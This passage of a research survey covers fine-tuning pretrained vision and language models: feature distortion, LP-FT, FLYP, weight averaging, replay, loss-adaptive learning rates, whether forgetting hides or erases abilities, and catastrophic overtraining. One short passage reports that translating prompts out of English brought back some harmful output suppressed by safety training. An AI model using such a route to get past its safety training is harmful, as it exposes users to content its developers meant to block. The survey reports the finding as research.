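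where η is the learning rate, V₀ is the starting head, and δᵢ is the gap between the correct label and the model's predicted probabilities on training example i. The kernel Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly training on example i moves the features of x. When the feature layers are linear and x is perpendicular to the training data, Θ is zero and the result of the Stanford group follows as a special case.

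A fitted head shrinks δ, as in the original theory. Tomihari and Sato found that a large head also helps. The output is the head times the features, so with a head 25 times as large, the features need to move only about 1/25 as far to change the output by the same amount. Linear probing makes the head large because the standard classification loss keeps falling as answers become more confident, and only the head can change. On a small dataset of inference questions, the size of the head rose from 0.95 to 24.8 during linear probing, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 0.96.

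Tomihari and Sato tested this with RoBERTa-base, a small older language model, on 13 text classification datasets. LP-FT did better than fine-tuning on both familiar and unfamiliar text, and its features changed less. They also rescaled the head before fine-tuning, and making it larger almost always made the features change less. This is good evidence that the head's size has an effect independent of its accuracy.

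A large head can also make the model overconfident. On one dataset, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was about the same after LP-FT (21.7 points) as after fine-tuning (21.2 points), but the largest gap at any level of confidence was 64 points after LP-FT and 53 after fine-tuning. Dividing all the scores by one number fitted on held-out data cut the average gap to about 5 points for both methods, and the largest gap to 14 points for LP-FT and 26 for fine-tuning. The approximation behind the theory covers a single pass through the data and may not describe longer training well.

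Other work suggests that fully fitting the head before fine-tuning may not be best. If linear probing classifies every fine-tuning example correctly and with confidence, the error is close to zero, so the features hardly change during fine-tuning, even where a change would help. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) found that stopping the head's training before it converged gave higher validation accuracy after fine-tuning. *A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) points to a second cause of poor OOD accuracy. Fine-tuning tends to make a model rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label and ignore the richer pretrained ones. On synthetic images that pair a simple pattern with a complex one, moderate distortion after a suitable linear probe reduced this reliance, as long as the simple pattern did not predict the label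 too reliably.

With vision transformers, performance on unfamiliar data also depends on which frozen features are used and how the model is trained. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that under distribution shift, a head on an intermediate layer can beat one on the final layer. A linear probe on the last layer may therefore understate what a frozen model can do. *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* (2022) compared two common optimizers on seven models and five shift benchmarks. The choice of optimizer made a large difference for newer architectures and a smaller one for ResNets.

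### Evidence against parts of the theory

*Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2025), a paper on CLIP-type models, still starts from the observation that naive fine-tuning reduces robustness. This effect is well established for such models, but the explanation for it is less certain.

In *Lipsum-FT*, Nam, Heo and Lee (2024) fine-tuned CLIP vision transformers on the photographs in DomainNet and tested them on paintings, clip art, infographics and sketches. Accuracy on photographs rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, while average accuracy on the four other styles fell from 58.3% to 54.7%. The features of the other styles changed more than those of photographs, the opposite of what the feature distortion theory predicts. Nam and colleagues suggest that real models don't meet two of the theory's assumptions, that the networks are linear and that the unfamiliar images are perpendicular to the familiar ones.

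A random starting head can't have caused the loss of accuracy on the other styles, because Nam and colleagues started with a useful one. They built it from text descriptions of the classes, which CLIP can compare with images to classify them without any fine-tuning. Their explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the connection between the image and text halves of the model. They measured how much it changed the match between images and random strings of text. Across several fine-tuning methods, a larger change went with a larger relative loss of OOD accuracy. This correlation doesn't establish cause, but the change in the match gives a measure of damage that doesn't depend on which features moved most.

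Fine-tuning can also reduce accuracy on classes missing from the fine-tuning data. In *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned classifiers on a new style of image, using only about half of the many classes the classifiers already recognized. In one case, accuracy rose by about 60 points on the classes used in fine-tuning but fell from about 23% to 3% on the missing ones.

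When Mai and colleagues ignored the classification head and assigned each image to the class whose average features were closest, they found that fine-tuning had improved accuracy on the classes absent from the fine-tuning data. The model could also still tell the absent classes apart from one another. It did worse on them because fine-tuning had raised the scores of the fine-tuned classes so much that the model assigned most images of absent classes to them. Adding one constant to the scores of all the absent classes recovered their accuracy and often beat a more elaborate method designed for the problem.

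This supports the idea that the head and the features no longer fit each other, but not the idea that the features of inputs outside the fine-tuning data fail to change along with the rest. Mai and colleagues give a partial explanation. In a real network, each training step moves the features of an absent-class image in a way that depends on the most similar fine-tuning images. A model that learns a new drawing style from cats and dogs can therefore also get better at drawings of horses. In the linear theory, an input perpendicular to the fine-tuning data doesn't benefit in this way.

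The test images in this experiment had the same style as the fine-tuning images, so it doesn't show that features also improve when the style changes, as it did when the Stanford group fine-tuned on sketches and tested on photographs. The result also depended on the optimizer. With plain gradient descent, it held across a range of settings, and even when the fine-tuned classes were animals and the absent ones were vehicles. With Adam, a popular optimizer that adapts the step size for each weight, badly chosen settings caused noticeable damage, and the result held only when the learning rate and weight decay were small enough.

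## Which ways of fine-tuning protect accuracy on unfamiliar data?

LP-FT protects pretrained features by fitting the head before updating the other weights. Other methods are also designed to fit the fine-tuning data without changing the network more than necessary. In the talk *Rethinking fine-tuning to mitigate feature distortion*, Raghunathan divides the developer's choices into which weights to update, which loss to minimize and how to set the optimizer. A developer can also mix the original weights back in after fine-tuning, or mix pretraining data into the fine-tuning data.

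Goyal, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Finetune like you pretrain*, compared several of these options on a CLIP vision transformer. The team, mostly from Carnegie Mellon, included Raghunathan and Kolter and chose every setting using familiar data only. The table gives scores in percent. The ImageNet column for unfamiliar data averages five shifted test sets. The wildlife column gives macro F1, which weights rare and common animals equally, on photographs from new cameras. The satellite column gives accuracy in the worst region.

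| Method | ImageNet, familiar | ImageNet, unfamiliar | Wildlife, unfamiliar | Satellite, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP, no fine-tuning | 68.3 | 58.7 | 11.0 | 18.7 |
| Linear probing | 79.9 | 57.2 | 31.1 | 30.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 81.4 | 54.8 | 35.0 | 39.2 |
| Penalty on moving the weights | 81.6 | 57.9 | 35.3 | 39.4 |
| LP-FT | 81.8 | 60.5 | 34.7 | 40.4 |
| FLYP (pretraining loss) | 82.6 | 60.2 | 35.6 | 41.3 |
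| Full fine-tuning, weights averaged | 82.5 | 61.3 | 35.0 | – |
| LP-FT, weights averaged | 82.1 | 61.8 | 35.7 | – |
| FLYP, weights averaged | 82.9 | 63.2 | 37.1 | – |

### Updating fewer weights

The simplest protection is to freeze part of the network. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, a workshop talk, recommends tuning only selected parts, such as the head, the embedding layers, or a prefix (a few trained vectors placed before the input). Linear probing is the extreme case. In the table, it beat full fine-tuning by 2.4 points on the ImageNet shifts but did worse by 3.9 points on wildlife images and 8.7 on satellite images. The original CLIP model did poorly on both of the latter tasks, so its features needed to change.

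A penalty on the distance between the new weights and the pretrained ones lets every weight change but keeps the changes small. It improved the accuracy of full fine-tuning by 3.1 points on the ImageNet shifts and by almost nothing on the other two.

Freezing a very small part of the network can matter more, depending on the optimizer. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every weight's gradient by the same learning rate. AdamW, the other common optimizer, also divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients usually are. If one layer's gradients are ten times larger than the other layers', SGD moves that layer's weights about ten times as far, while AdamW moves them about as far as the other layers' weights.

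*How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* found that the first layer of vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, had much larger gradients than the other layers at the start of fine-tuning. This layer turns patches of the image into vectors and holds less than 1% of the weights. Because its gradients are so large, SGD either changes it too much or changes the rest of the network too little.

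The researchers tested this explanation by freezing the first layer and training everything else with SGD. Across seven models and five shifts, OOD accuracy averaged 72.0% for SGD, 76.0% for AdamW and 76.7% for SGD with the frozen layer. Freezing the layer added little to AdamW (76.5%), as expected if AdamW already avoids the problem. The differences were largest for the larger of two CLIP models. On the tumor data, its accuracy at the new hospital was 83.2% with SGD, 95.9% with AdamW and 96.5% with SGD and the frozen layer, although all three versions scored above 99% at the training hospitals. When fine-tuned on sketches, it scored 60.8% on photographs with SGD and 93.8% with AdamW.

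The large first-layer gradients seem to come from a mismatch between pretraining and fine-tuning. The researchers pretrained the same ResNet once with AdamW and once with SGD. The AdamW version had large first-layer gradients and did worse on unfamiliar data when fine-tuned with SGD. The SGD version had neither problem.

These results support the idea that unnecessary changes to pretrained features do harm, but the mechanism differs from the one in the feature distortion theory. In that theory, the damage starts with a badly placed head, and the features change along with it, whereas here the first layer changes too much. Both mechanisms could operate at once, since these experiments started with random heads, and combining the frozen layer with LP-FT brought further gains. The results also suggest that some of the accuracy a model loses in fine-tuning is due to the optimizer.

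SGD is sometimes better than AdamW. For one vision transformer pretrained on labeled images, accuracy at the new hospital was 92.6% with SGD and 87.9% with AdamW. SGD also usually did better on the Living-17 animals when a model had been pretrained on similar images. It uses less memory too. Fine-tuning the larger CLIP model took 7.1 GB with AdamW and 4.8 GB with the version of SGD that used the least memory, which also had slightly higher average OOD accuracy.

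### Keeping the pretraining objective

CLIP learns by matching images with captions. Each training step takes a batch of B images and their captions. If f(I) and g(T) are the features of an image and a caption, scaled to length one, the loss for image i is

−log [ exp(f(Iᵢ)·g(Tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(f(Iᵢ)·g(Tⱼ)) ]

where j runs over all the captions in the batch. A second term does the same for each caption over all the images. The loss is low when each image is closer to its own caption than to the others. Standard fine-tuning drops the text half and trains the image half with an ordinary classification head.

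Goyal and colleagues kept the original loss instead. Their method, FLYP (for "finetune like you pretrain"), turns each label into a caption such as "a photo of a bus" and continues training both halves of the model. To classify a new image, it picks the class whose caption features are closest to the image's. It beat full fine-tuning on every shift in the table, by 5.4 points on the ImageNet shifts, 0.6 on wildlife and 2.1 on satellite images. The gain on satellite images is larger than the variation between runs, but the gain on wildlife is not.

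It isn't clear why this works. The researchers removed one part of the method at a time to find out:

- They replaced the matching loss with the usual classification loss, but still trained both halves. The wildlife score fell by 2 points on familiar cameras and 0.6 on new ones.
- They froze the text half, and the same scores fell by 2.5 and 1.3 points.
- They used one caption template instead of 80, which made no difference.
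- They removed what looks like a flaw. With two classes and a batch of 256 tissue patches, about half the other captions in the batch are also correct for any given patch, yet the loss pushes the patch away from them. Leaving out those terms lowered accuracy on tumor patches by 1.3 points.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning should match pretraining exactly, but call the reason an open question. One possible explanation comes from Nam and colleagues, who found that CLIP models that lost more OOD accuracy also had larger changes in the match between their image and text halves. FLYP keeps training that match, though nobody seems to have shown that this is why it works.

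### Averaging the old and new weights

WiSE-FT, a method from the University of Washington, works after fine-tuning is finished. If θ₀ are the original weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, the final model uses

θ = αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₀

where α lies between 0 and 1. This takes no extra training. Goyal and colleagues tried ten values of α and kept the one with the best accuracy on familiar validation data.

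Averaging raised full fine-tuning's accuracy from 54.8% to 61.3% on the ImageNet shifts and from 81.4% to 82.5% on familiar images. The gain on unfamiliar data was larger than LP-FT or FLYP achieved alone. But averaging didn't change full fine-tuning's wildlife scores, and it didn't help the methods that FLYP was compared with on satellite images. Averaging seems to work only when the original model can already do the task. Even on familiar data, the original CLIP scored only 8.7% on wildlife and 20.4% on satellite images, so it probably had little to contribute.

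The claim in the paper's abstract that FLYP beats LP-FT by more than 1 point on unfamiliar data holds only with weight averaging. Averaged over seven shifts, FLYP leads by 1.3 points with weight averaging, but the two are tied at about 54% without it. FLYP's lead of about 1.2 points on familiar data doesn't depend on weight averaging.

### Unfamiliar validation data, and biased training data

All these experiments chose their settings using familiar data. AutoFT instead tunes the hyperparameters of fine-tuning on a small labeled set of unfamiliar data. A hospital would therefore have to diagnose some of its own patches, and the chosen settings may not suit a different hospital. Tuning only a few settings may not help much. In the Stanford experiments, choosing the learning rate and stopping point this way added only 2 points to full fine-tuning.

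Protecting pretrained features can't solve every problem either. In 2024, a group at MIT found that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to inputs unlike its fine-tuning data, but does not help with biases in the fine-tuning data itself. Suppose every waterbird in the fine-tuning photographs is over water and every landbird is over land. Even if the pretrained features described both the bird and the background perfectly, a head that uses the bird and a head that uses the background would fit these photographs equally well. Distinguishing between them would require other data, such as photographs of waterbirds on land.

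The Waterbirds benchmark in *How to Fine-Tune Vision Models with SGD* is a milder version of this problem, in which the background usually matches the bird in the fine-tuning data. The best method for the smaller CLIP model scored 97.9% on familiar images and 80.4% when the background no longer matched the bird. Plain SGD scored only 62.5% on those images, so the fine-tuning method can still affect how much a model relies on the background.

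### Replaying pretraining data

The vision experiments test the same task on new kinds of image, while most language-model experiments test whether a model fine-tuned on one task can still do others.

Replay mixes pretraining data into the fine-tuning data, traditionally to prevent catastrophic forgetting. Kotha and Liang (2026) found in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* that it can also improve performance on the new task. They pretrained small models with 150 million weights on web text, then fine-tuned them on 4 million tokens of math, code or instructions. A fraction ρ of the fine-tuning steps used fresh web text instead. They shortened pretraining to keep the total number of steps fixed.

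The best amount of replay lowered the loss on new examples of the target task in all three domains. Kotha and Liang report that fine-tuning without replay would need 1.09 times as much target data to do as well on code, the domain least like the web text, and up to 1.87 times as much on the other two. Performance on web text also fell less with replay.

Replay may help for two reasons. It slightly softens the jump in loss during the first steps of fine-tuning, and it may keep the model from overfitting a small, noisy dataset, as it did in a simple regression model. The benefit disappeared when three-quarters of the target data had already appeared in pretraining.

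Developers who fine-tune somebody else's model usually don't have its pretraining data, so Kotha and Liang replayed public substitutes when fine-tuning Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion weights. Mixing general instruction data into training on web navigation improved accuracy by up to 4.5%, from a baseline of 32.9% without replay. Mixing web text into training on Basque improved question answering by up to 2%. These gains are modest, and replaying a fraction ρ of the time takes 1/(1 − ρ) times as many steps, so replaying half the time doubles the number of steps. Kotha and Liang didn't test whether the new skill holds up better on unfamiliar data.

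### Taking smaller steps when the loss is high

Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, of UC San Diego, avoid the need for old data by changing only the learning rate. They proved that under standard boundedness assumptions, the rise in the loss on old tasks from one training step is at most

C₁η√L + C₂η²L

where η is the learning rate, L is the current loss on the fine-tuning batch, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The gradient is proportional to the gap between the model's predicted probabilities and the correct ones, and that gap is at most a constant times √L. A step of size η therefore moves the weights by at most a constant times η√L, which limits how much any old answer can change.

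Their method, FINCH, keeps η√L constant by setting the learning rate η in proportion to 1/√L, where L is the loss, up to a fixed maximum. When the loss is 4, the learning rate is half what it would be at a loss of 1. The learning rate is therefore lowest early in training, when the model fits the new data worst. The proof covers SGD, while the experiments used AdamW. The proof also gives only an upper bound on forgetting, so actual forgetting may not follow this formula.

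Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH on two models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B, and three tasks: learning facts about fictional authors, answering chemistry questions and following instructions in Galician. They measured forgetting as the average change on four general benchmarks. LoRA, one of the methods in the table, freezes the original weights and trains a small added correction.

| Method | Accuracy on new facts (Qwen3-4B) | Change on general benchmarks (Qwen3-4B, new facts) | Average change, all six settings |
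|---|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | −10.3 |
| Small fixed learning rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | −0.8 |
| Penalty on moving the weights | 83.5 | −5.4 | −9.9 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | −6.1 |
| WiSE-FT, α = 0.5 | 82.5 | −15.7 | −12.6 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | −0.7 |

A small fixed learning rate prevented forgetting almost as well as FINCH, but the model learned much less. With FINCH, the model learned about as much as with standard fine-tuning. FINCH also cut the drop on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids common falsehoods, from 13.9 points to 2.6. FINCH preserved calibration less well. The Brier score, which measures the error in a model's stated confidence, still worsened by 9.1 points, compared with 14.7 for standard fine-tuning.

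Some of the measured forgetting may be a change in style. After standard fine-tuning on the new facts, Qwen3-4B's answers on the instruction-following benchmark shrank from about 1,720 characters to 570, which could violate instructions about length or format. The largest model tested had 8 billion weights, so it's uncertain whether the results hold for much larger ones.

### What carries over from images to language

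Weight averaging is the clearest example of a method that didn't carry over well. In tests by Prashant and colleagues, it caused more forgetting than standard fine-tuning in five of six settings, though in one of them the difference was only 0.1 points. This is odd because averaging should bring a model closer to the original. One possible reason is that they chose each method's hyperparameters by its score on the new task, which would favor runs that changed the weights a lot before averaging. They also fixed α at 0.5 instead of tuning it, so these results are weak evidence against the method.

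LP-FT has the best evidence for both images and language, since it helped with images in the Stanford experiments and with text classification in Tomihari and Sato's. But it needs a separate head to train first, and a chat model that writes free text doesn't get a new one. Limiting the size of the steps also helped in both areas, using AdamW or a frozen first layer for images and FINCH for language. These are different techniques, and the image experiments didn't test FINCH. The frozen first layer worked on several kinds of vision model besides CLIP, while the evidence for replay here comes only from language models.

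The evidence for FLYP comes only from CLIP-type models. The method has no direct equivalent for language models, because their standard fine-tuning already uses the pretraining loss, next-token prediction, and they still forget.

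## Does fine-tuning erase a language model's abilities or hide them?

When a fine-tuned model scores worse on old tasks, fine-tuning may have overwritten what the model needs for those tasks, or the model may still have the ability but no longer use it when asked in the usual way. A developer can often recover a hidden ability with little or no old training data. An unwanted ability that fine-tuning only hides can also come back.

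### Guessing the task

In their ICLR 2024 paper, *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*, Suhas Kotha, Jacob Springer and Raghunathan proposed that a language model implicitly infers which task a prompt poses. They argued that fine-tuning shifts this inference toward the fine-tuning task, while the model's earlier abilities stay in the network.

They tested the idea on transformers trained to do linear regression from examples in the prompt. Each prompt lists inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule, and the model has to predict the output for a new input. This use of examples in a prompt is called in-context learning. Pretraining mixed two kinds of prompt. In one kind the rule could be any linear rule, and in the other it came from a fixed list. An ideal predictor works out the probability g that the rule is on the list and blends two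 answers:

prediction = g · (best answer if the rule is on the list) + (1 − g) · (best answer if it could be any rule)

Fine-tuning on list prompts alone improved the model's predictions on those prompts and made its predictions on open-ended prompts worse.

A small example shows how this could happen without any loss of ability. Suppose the list contains only the slopes 1 and −1, open-ended slopes follow a standard normal distribution, and the outputs contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The prompt gives one data point, x = 1 and y = 0.5. The best estimate of the slope is 0.96 if the rule is on the list and 0.40 if it isn't. If both kinds of prompt are equally common, g is 43% and the blended estimate is 0.64. If fine-tuning makes the model act as though 95% of prompts use the list, g rises to 94% and the estimate to 0.93. The model can still compute 0.40, but it gives that answer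 a weight of only 6%.

Conjugate prompting changes a prompt so that it looks less like the fine-tuning data but requires the same ability, then applies the reverse change to the answer. In the example, multiplying the output by 8 gives y = 4, which neither slope on the list could plausibly produce, so g falls almost to zero and the estimate is 3.2. Dividing by 8 gives 0.40. This kind of rescaling recovered some of the trained transformers' lost performance.

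Kotha and colleagues tested real language models for hidden abilities by translating prompts out of English. Instruction-tuning data are mostly in English, so translated prompts look less like them. Translation recovered part of the in-context learning that models had lost in instruction tuning, and some of the reasoning ability that others had lost when fine-tuned on code. The recovery was incomplete, but the rest may not be gone, since translation may also make a prompt harder for a model.

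The same method also brought back some of the harmful output that safety training suppresses. In a talk abstract published by Oregon State University, Raghunathan writes that pretrained knowledge can be hard to remove and warns against relying too much on fine-tuning for safety.

### Instruction tuning and the supplied context

A model can answer a question from the text in its prompt or from what it learned in pretraining. In the Carnegie Mellon paper *Context-Parametric Inversion* (2024), Goyal, Baek, Kolter, Raghunathan and colleagues found that a model's reliance on the prompt first rises and then falls during instruction tuning, though one might expect it to keep rising.

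They measured it with passages that contradict well-known facts. In one passage, an earthquake leads the Afghan government to move the capital to Herat. A model that relies on the passage names Herat when asked for the capital, while one that relies on memory names Kabul. In another test, the model must end a famous quotation with the wrong word.

When the researchers fine-tuned Llama2-7B on TULU, a general instruction dataset, its accuracy on the fictional world facts rose from 40% to almost 90% and then gradually declined. Its accuracy on the quotations rose from 40% to 70% before falling, and peaked well before the end of the first pass through the data. Average accuracy over the tests went from about 30% to 60% and back to about 35%. Meanwhile, average performance on four standard benchmarks kept improving. One of the four is a reading-comprehension test, but its passages agree with known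 facts, so it can't show whether a model uses the passage or its memory. The researchers found the same rise and fall with two other models and two other datasets.

They then removed parts of Alpaca, another instruction dataset, to find the cause:

- They removed the 5% of examples that mention countries or capitals, so that the model couldn't memorize facts that contradicted the test passages. Reliance on context still fell.
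- They kept only the examples that come with a context, about 30% of the data. It still fell.
- They removed the quarter of examples whose answers the model found easiest to predict without the context. It barely fell.

The decline therefore seems to come from examples whose context repeats facts the model has already memorized. Early in fine-tuning, the examples that can't be answered without the context have the highest loss, so they dominate the updates, and the model learns to use the context. After that, the redundant examples contribute relatively more to the updates. The model can lower its loss on them further by using its memory, which makes it rely less on the context.

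Goyal and colleagues proved a version of this for a transformer with one layer and one attention head, the component that decides how strongly to draw on each earlier token. Let

M = p(context answer) / [p(context answer) + p(remembered answer)]

on a test question where the two answers conflict. Under their assumptions and for a suitable learning rate, M is higher after one training step than at the start, and lower again after the second. In Llama2-7B, average attention to the context also rose and then fell, though they don't claim that this caused the change in answers.

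The remedies helped on only some tests. Adding examples with altered facts, equal to 10% of Alpaca, improved accuracy on similar questions but not on the quotations, and it cut reading-comprehension accuracy from 76% to 62%. Updating only the weights that determine attention helped on the world facts but not on the other two tests.

This looks more like a change in which source the model relies on than a loss of the ability to read. But an instruction to answer only from the supplied context didn't stop the decline, so a hidden ability may not return just because the user asks. The format of the prompt may matter more. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning*, linked a similar loss to the chat format. They also found that instructions that depend on earlier context were rare in three tuning datasets, and that marking them during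 fine-tuning improved performance on tasks that need the context.

### Fast suppression and slow drift

Experiments by Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) suggest that fine-tuning hides a language model's abilities quickly and erodes them slowly. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, they pretrained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar in which each symbol expands into two lower-level symbols, over four levels. In the main experiment, every symbol had six interchangeable expansions, and the fine-tuning data used only three of them. Fine-tuning therefore introduced no new rules, and the researchers could track what happened to the omitted ones.

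Before fine-tuning, about half of the expansions in the model's own output used deleted rules. Fine-tuning quickly cut that share almost to zero. To test whether the model could still interpret the deleted rules, Luo and colleagues swapped a kept expansion in the input for a deleted one with the same meaning and compared the model's internal representations. The representations stayed nearly identical for orders of magnitude more training steps than the output took to change, then diverged. Over the same period, the model could still use text containing deleted rules to predict what came next.

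When the researchers varied the learning rate η, the time to suppression scaled as 1/η and the time to representational loss as 1/η². Tripling the learning rate would thus bring suppression in a third of the time and representational loss in a ninth. The time needed to move a weight a given distance scales as 1/η if successive updates push it in the same direction, because it moves a distance proportional to ηt in t steps. The time scales as 1/η² if the updates are random noise, because the distance is then proportional to η√t. A penalty that pulled the weights back toward their pretrained values delayed or prevented the slow representational loss without stopping the suppression.

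Luo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a language model with 34 million weights, pretrained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. Well before step 100, the model had almost stopped writing French, but its representations of French sentences deteriorated only after that. The gap between the two stages was much shorter than in the grammar experiment. In larger code models, they found this separation only in limited cases.

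Sometimes further training on the new data undoes the suppression. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) pretrained a transformer on two groups of invented biographies. Each group drew its facts, such as cities and employers, from a separate half of the possible answers. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers came only from the second group's half. Recall of the first group's facts collapsed, then partly recovered even though those facts never reappeared, and then slowly declined.

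Their explanation is that similar questions produce similar internal states, so learning a new fact moves the states for old questions too. If α is the overlap between questions and δ is the average error signal from the new facts, the state h of an old question changes at the rate

dh/dt ≈ −αδ

Every old state moves in the same direction, toward the half that contains the new answers. The states keep their positions relative to one another, so the old facts remain stored. When Palit and colleagues subtracted this common shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They attribute that decline to changes specific to each fact, whereas Luo and colleagues attribute the one they observed to noise, so the cause of lasting loss may depend on the content of the new data.

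### When there is no room for both

Some loss can be unavoidable because a model can store only a limited amount of information. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, cite estimates of 2–4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights would hold at most about 3 megabytes. They pretrained a model of that size on 100 billion tokens of mostly English text, about 17,000 tokens per weight, and compared it with a model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight.

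Both models then learned Spanish under a penalty for changing their predictions on text like the pretraining data. The model with 20 tokens per weight improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained model could improve at one only by getting worse at the other. Even a small model trained on both languages together until it stopped improving couldn't reach a low loss on both. This is stronger evidence that abilities are erased, not hidden, than a low score after fine-tuning is.

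When the model had spare capacity, forgetting depended mostly on how Marek and colleagues trained it. Lower learning rates reduced forgetting but required proportionally more steps, and the benefit eventually leveled off. The penalty worked even when the model generated the old text itself. When the team fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for designing computer hardware, the penalty almost eliminated the drop in scores on three general benchmarks. Ordinary next-token training on substitute pretraining data made forgetting worse, perhaps because the model had to learn that data as well.

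Most of Marek and colleagues' models had at most 46 million weights, so it's uncertain how often much larger models reach this limit. However, some models built to be cheap to run are trained on up to 60,000 tokens per weight. The researchers measured only the models' outputs, so their experiments with spare capacity don't show whether the forgotten material was hidden or erased.

### Testing whether an ability is still there

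Changing the prompt is the simplest test because it leaves the weights unchanged. If a translated prompt restores an ability, fine-tuning did not erase it. If the prompt fails to restore the ability, that is much weaker evidence that the ability is gone. In the grammar experiment, Luo and colleagues gave the fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules. The model interpreted that half correctly but continued the sequence almost entirely with kept rules. A tester who looked only at the output would have wrongly concluded that the model had lost the deleted rules.

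Brief retraining can reveal abilities that a new prompt doesn't. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, trained it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. The researchers took copies of the model saved during this last stage, retrained them for one pass through half of the old questions, and tested them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly 100% for copies from the first 150 steps and 96% for those from the end of training. Because the facts were random, the retraining couldn't have taught the model the answers to the test questions. Freezing the bottom layers during the training on new people kept accuracy on the old questions at 44%, compared with 11% without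 freezing.

Retraining is harder to interpret for a general skill, such as arithmetic, because practice on some problems can teach the model to solve others. The tester then needs to compare how fast the fine-tuned model relearns the skill with how fast a model that never had it learns it. Even this comparison can mislead. In the grammar experiment, the model relearned the simplest rules more slowly than an untrained network learned them. Relearning took longer and longer while the representations were still intact, because the model first had to undo a growing suppression.

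Another option is a probe, a simple classifier that reads the relevant information from the model's internal states. Luo and colleagues trained theirs only on kept rules and tested it on deleted ones, so the probe couldn't learn the deleted rules by itself. But a probe can find information that the model no longer uses, and its designer has to know what to look for, which is easy in an artificial grammar but much harder for something like good judgment.

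A tester who has the weights from before and after fine-tuning can also remove part of the change. Palit and colleagues did this with OLMo 2 1B, an open model with a billion weights, after teaching it new facts. They removed the largest component (the top singular direction) from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random component of the same size did nothing. The edit also removed some of the new facts, so it might merely have reversed the fine-tuning. To test this, they compared the edited model with ordinary checkpoints that knew equally many new facts. Once the model had learned some of the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than those checkpoints did.

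The edit also showed that waiting for an ability to return is an unreliable test of whether it was erased. When the new facts concerned real products, whose type hints at the manufacturer, recall of the old facts never recovered during training, but the edit brought most of them back. This result comes from one model and covers only short factual answers. An ability that depends on many parts of the network might not return when a single component is removed from each matrix.

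## Why can longer pretraining make a language model harder to fine-tune?

How much fine-tuning damages a language model also depends on the length of its pretraining. A common rule of thumb is that training on about 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of a fixed amount of compute. Developers of small models go far beyond that, because small models take little compute to run and their scores keep rising with more text. Meta, for example, pretrained Llama-3-8B on 15 trillion tokens, or almost 1,900 per weight.

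Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, reported that this extra pretraining can make the finished assistant worse. The team, mostly from Carnegie Mellon and including Raghunathan, called the effect catastrophic overtraining. Beyond some number of tokens, called the inflection point, further pretraining lowers a model's performance after later modification, even though the base model keeps improving.

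### Checkpoints from one training run

Springer and colleagues first used OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights. Its developers had published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned six of them, saved after 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens, on Anthropic-HH, a set of 180,000 instructions and responses. For each checkpoint they chose the learning rate that gave the best score on AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares the answers with those of a reference model. They also ran ten general benchmarks of reasoning, common sense and knowledge.

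The base model improved with every increase in pretraining. After fine-tuning, however, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on AlpacaEval than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% lower on ARC, a set of school science questions. It performed about as well as the checkpoint at 1.5 trillion, so the second half of pretraining brought no net gain after fine-tuning.

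The researchers used LLaVA, a method that connects a vision model to a language model, to teach the model to work with images. With more pretraining, the model scored higher on image tasks but lost more performance on text benchmarks. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, the loss was large enough that the longest-pretrained model ended up worse than earlier ones.

Springer and colleagues did not find catastrophic overtraining in OLMo models with 7 billion weights pretrained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for OLMo-1B, so the larger models may not have reached their inflection point, if they have one.

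The decline in OLMo-1B is small, and its cause is uncertain. All the checkpoints came from a single run in which the learning rate fell over time, so later checkpoints had more pretraining but were also saved at a lower learning rate. Either difference could have made them more fragile.

### Small models trained for the purpose

To remove this confound, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models, with 15, 30 and 90 million weights, on web text. For each size, they trained separate models on 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run. Models of the same size therefore finished at the same learning rate but differed in their amount of pretraining. With 128 billion tokens, the 30-million-weight model got about 4,300 tokens per weight, somewhat more than OLMo-1B.

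They measured damage by perplexity on new web text. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better. If it rises after a modification, the model has lost some of what it learned in pretraining.

The simplest modification was adding random noise to the weights. The researchers scaled the noise to the spread of the weights before pretraining, so models of the same size received the same amount. For each amount of noise, perplexity rose more the longer a model had been pretrained, which Springer and colleagues call progressive sensitivity.

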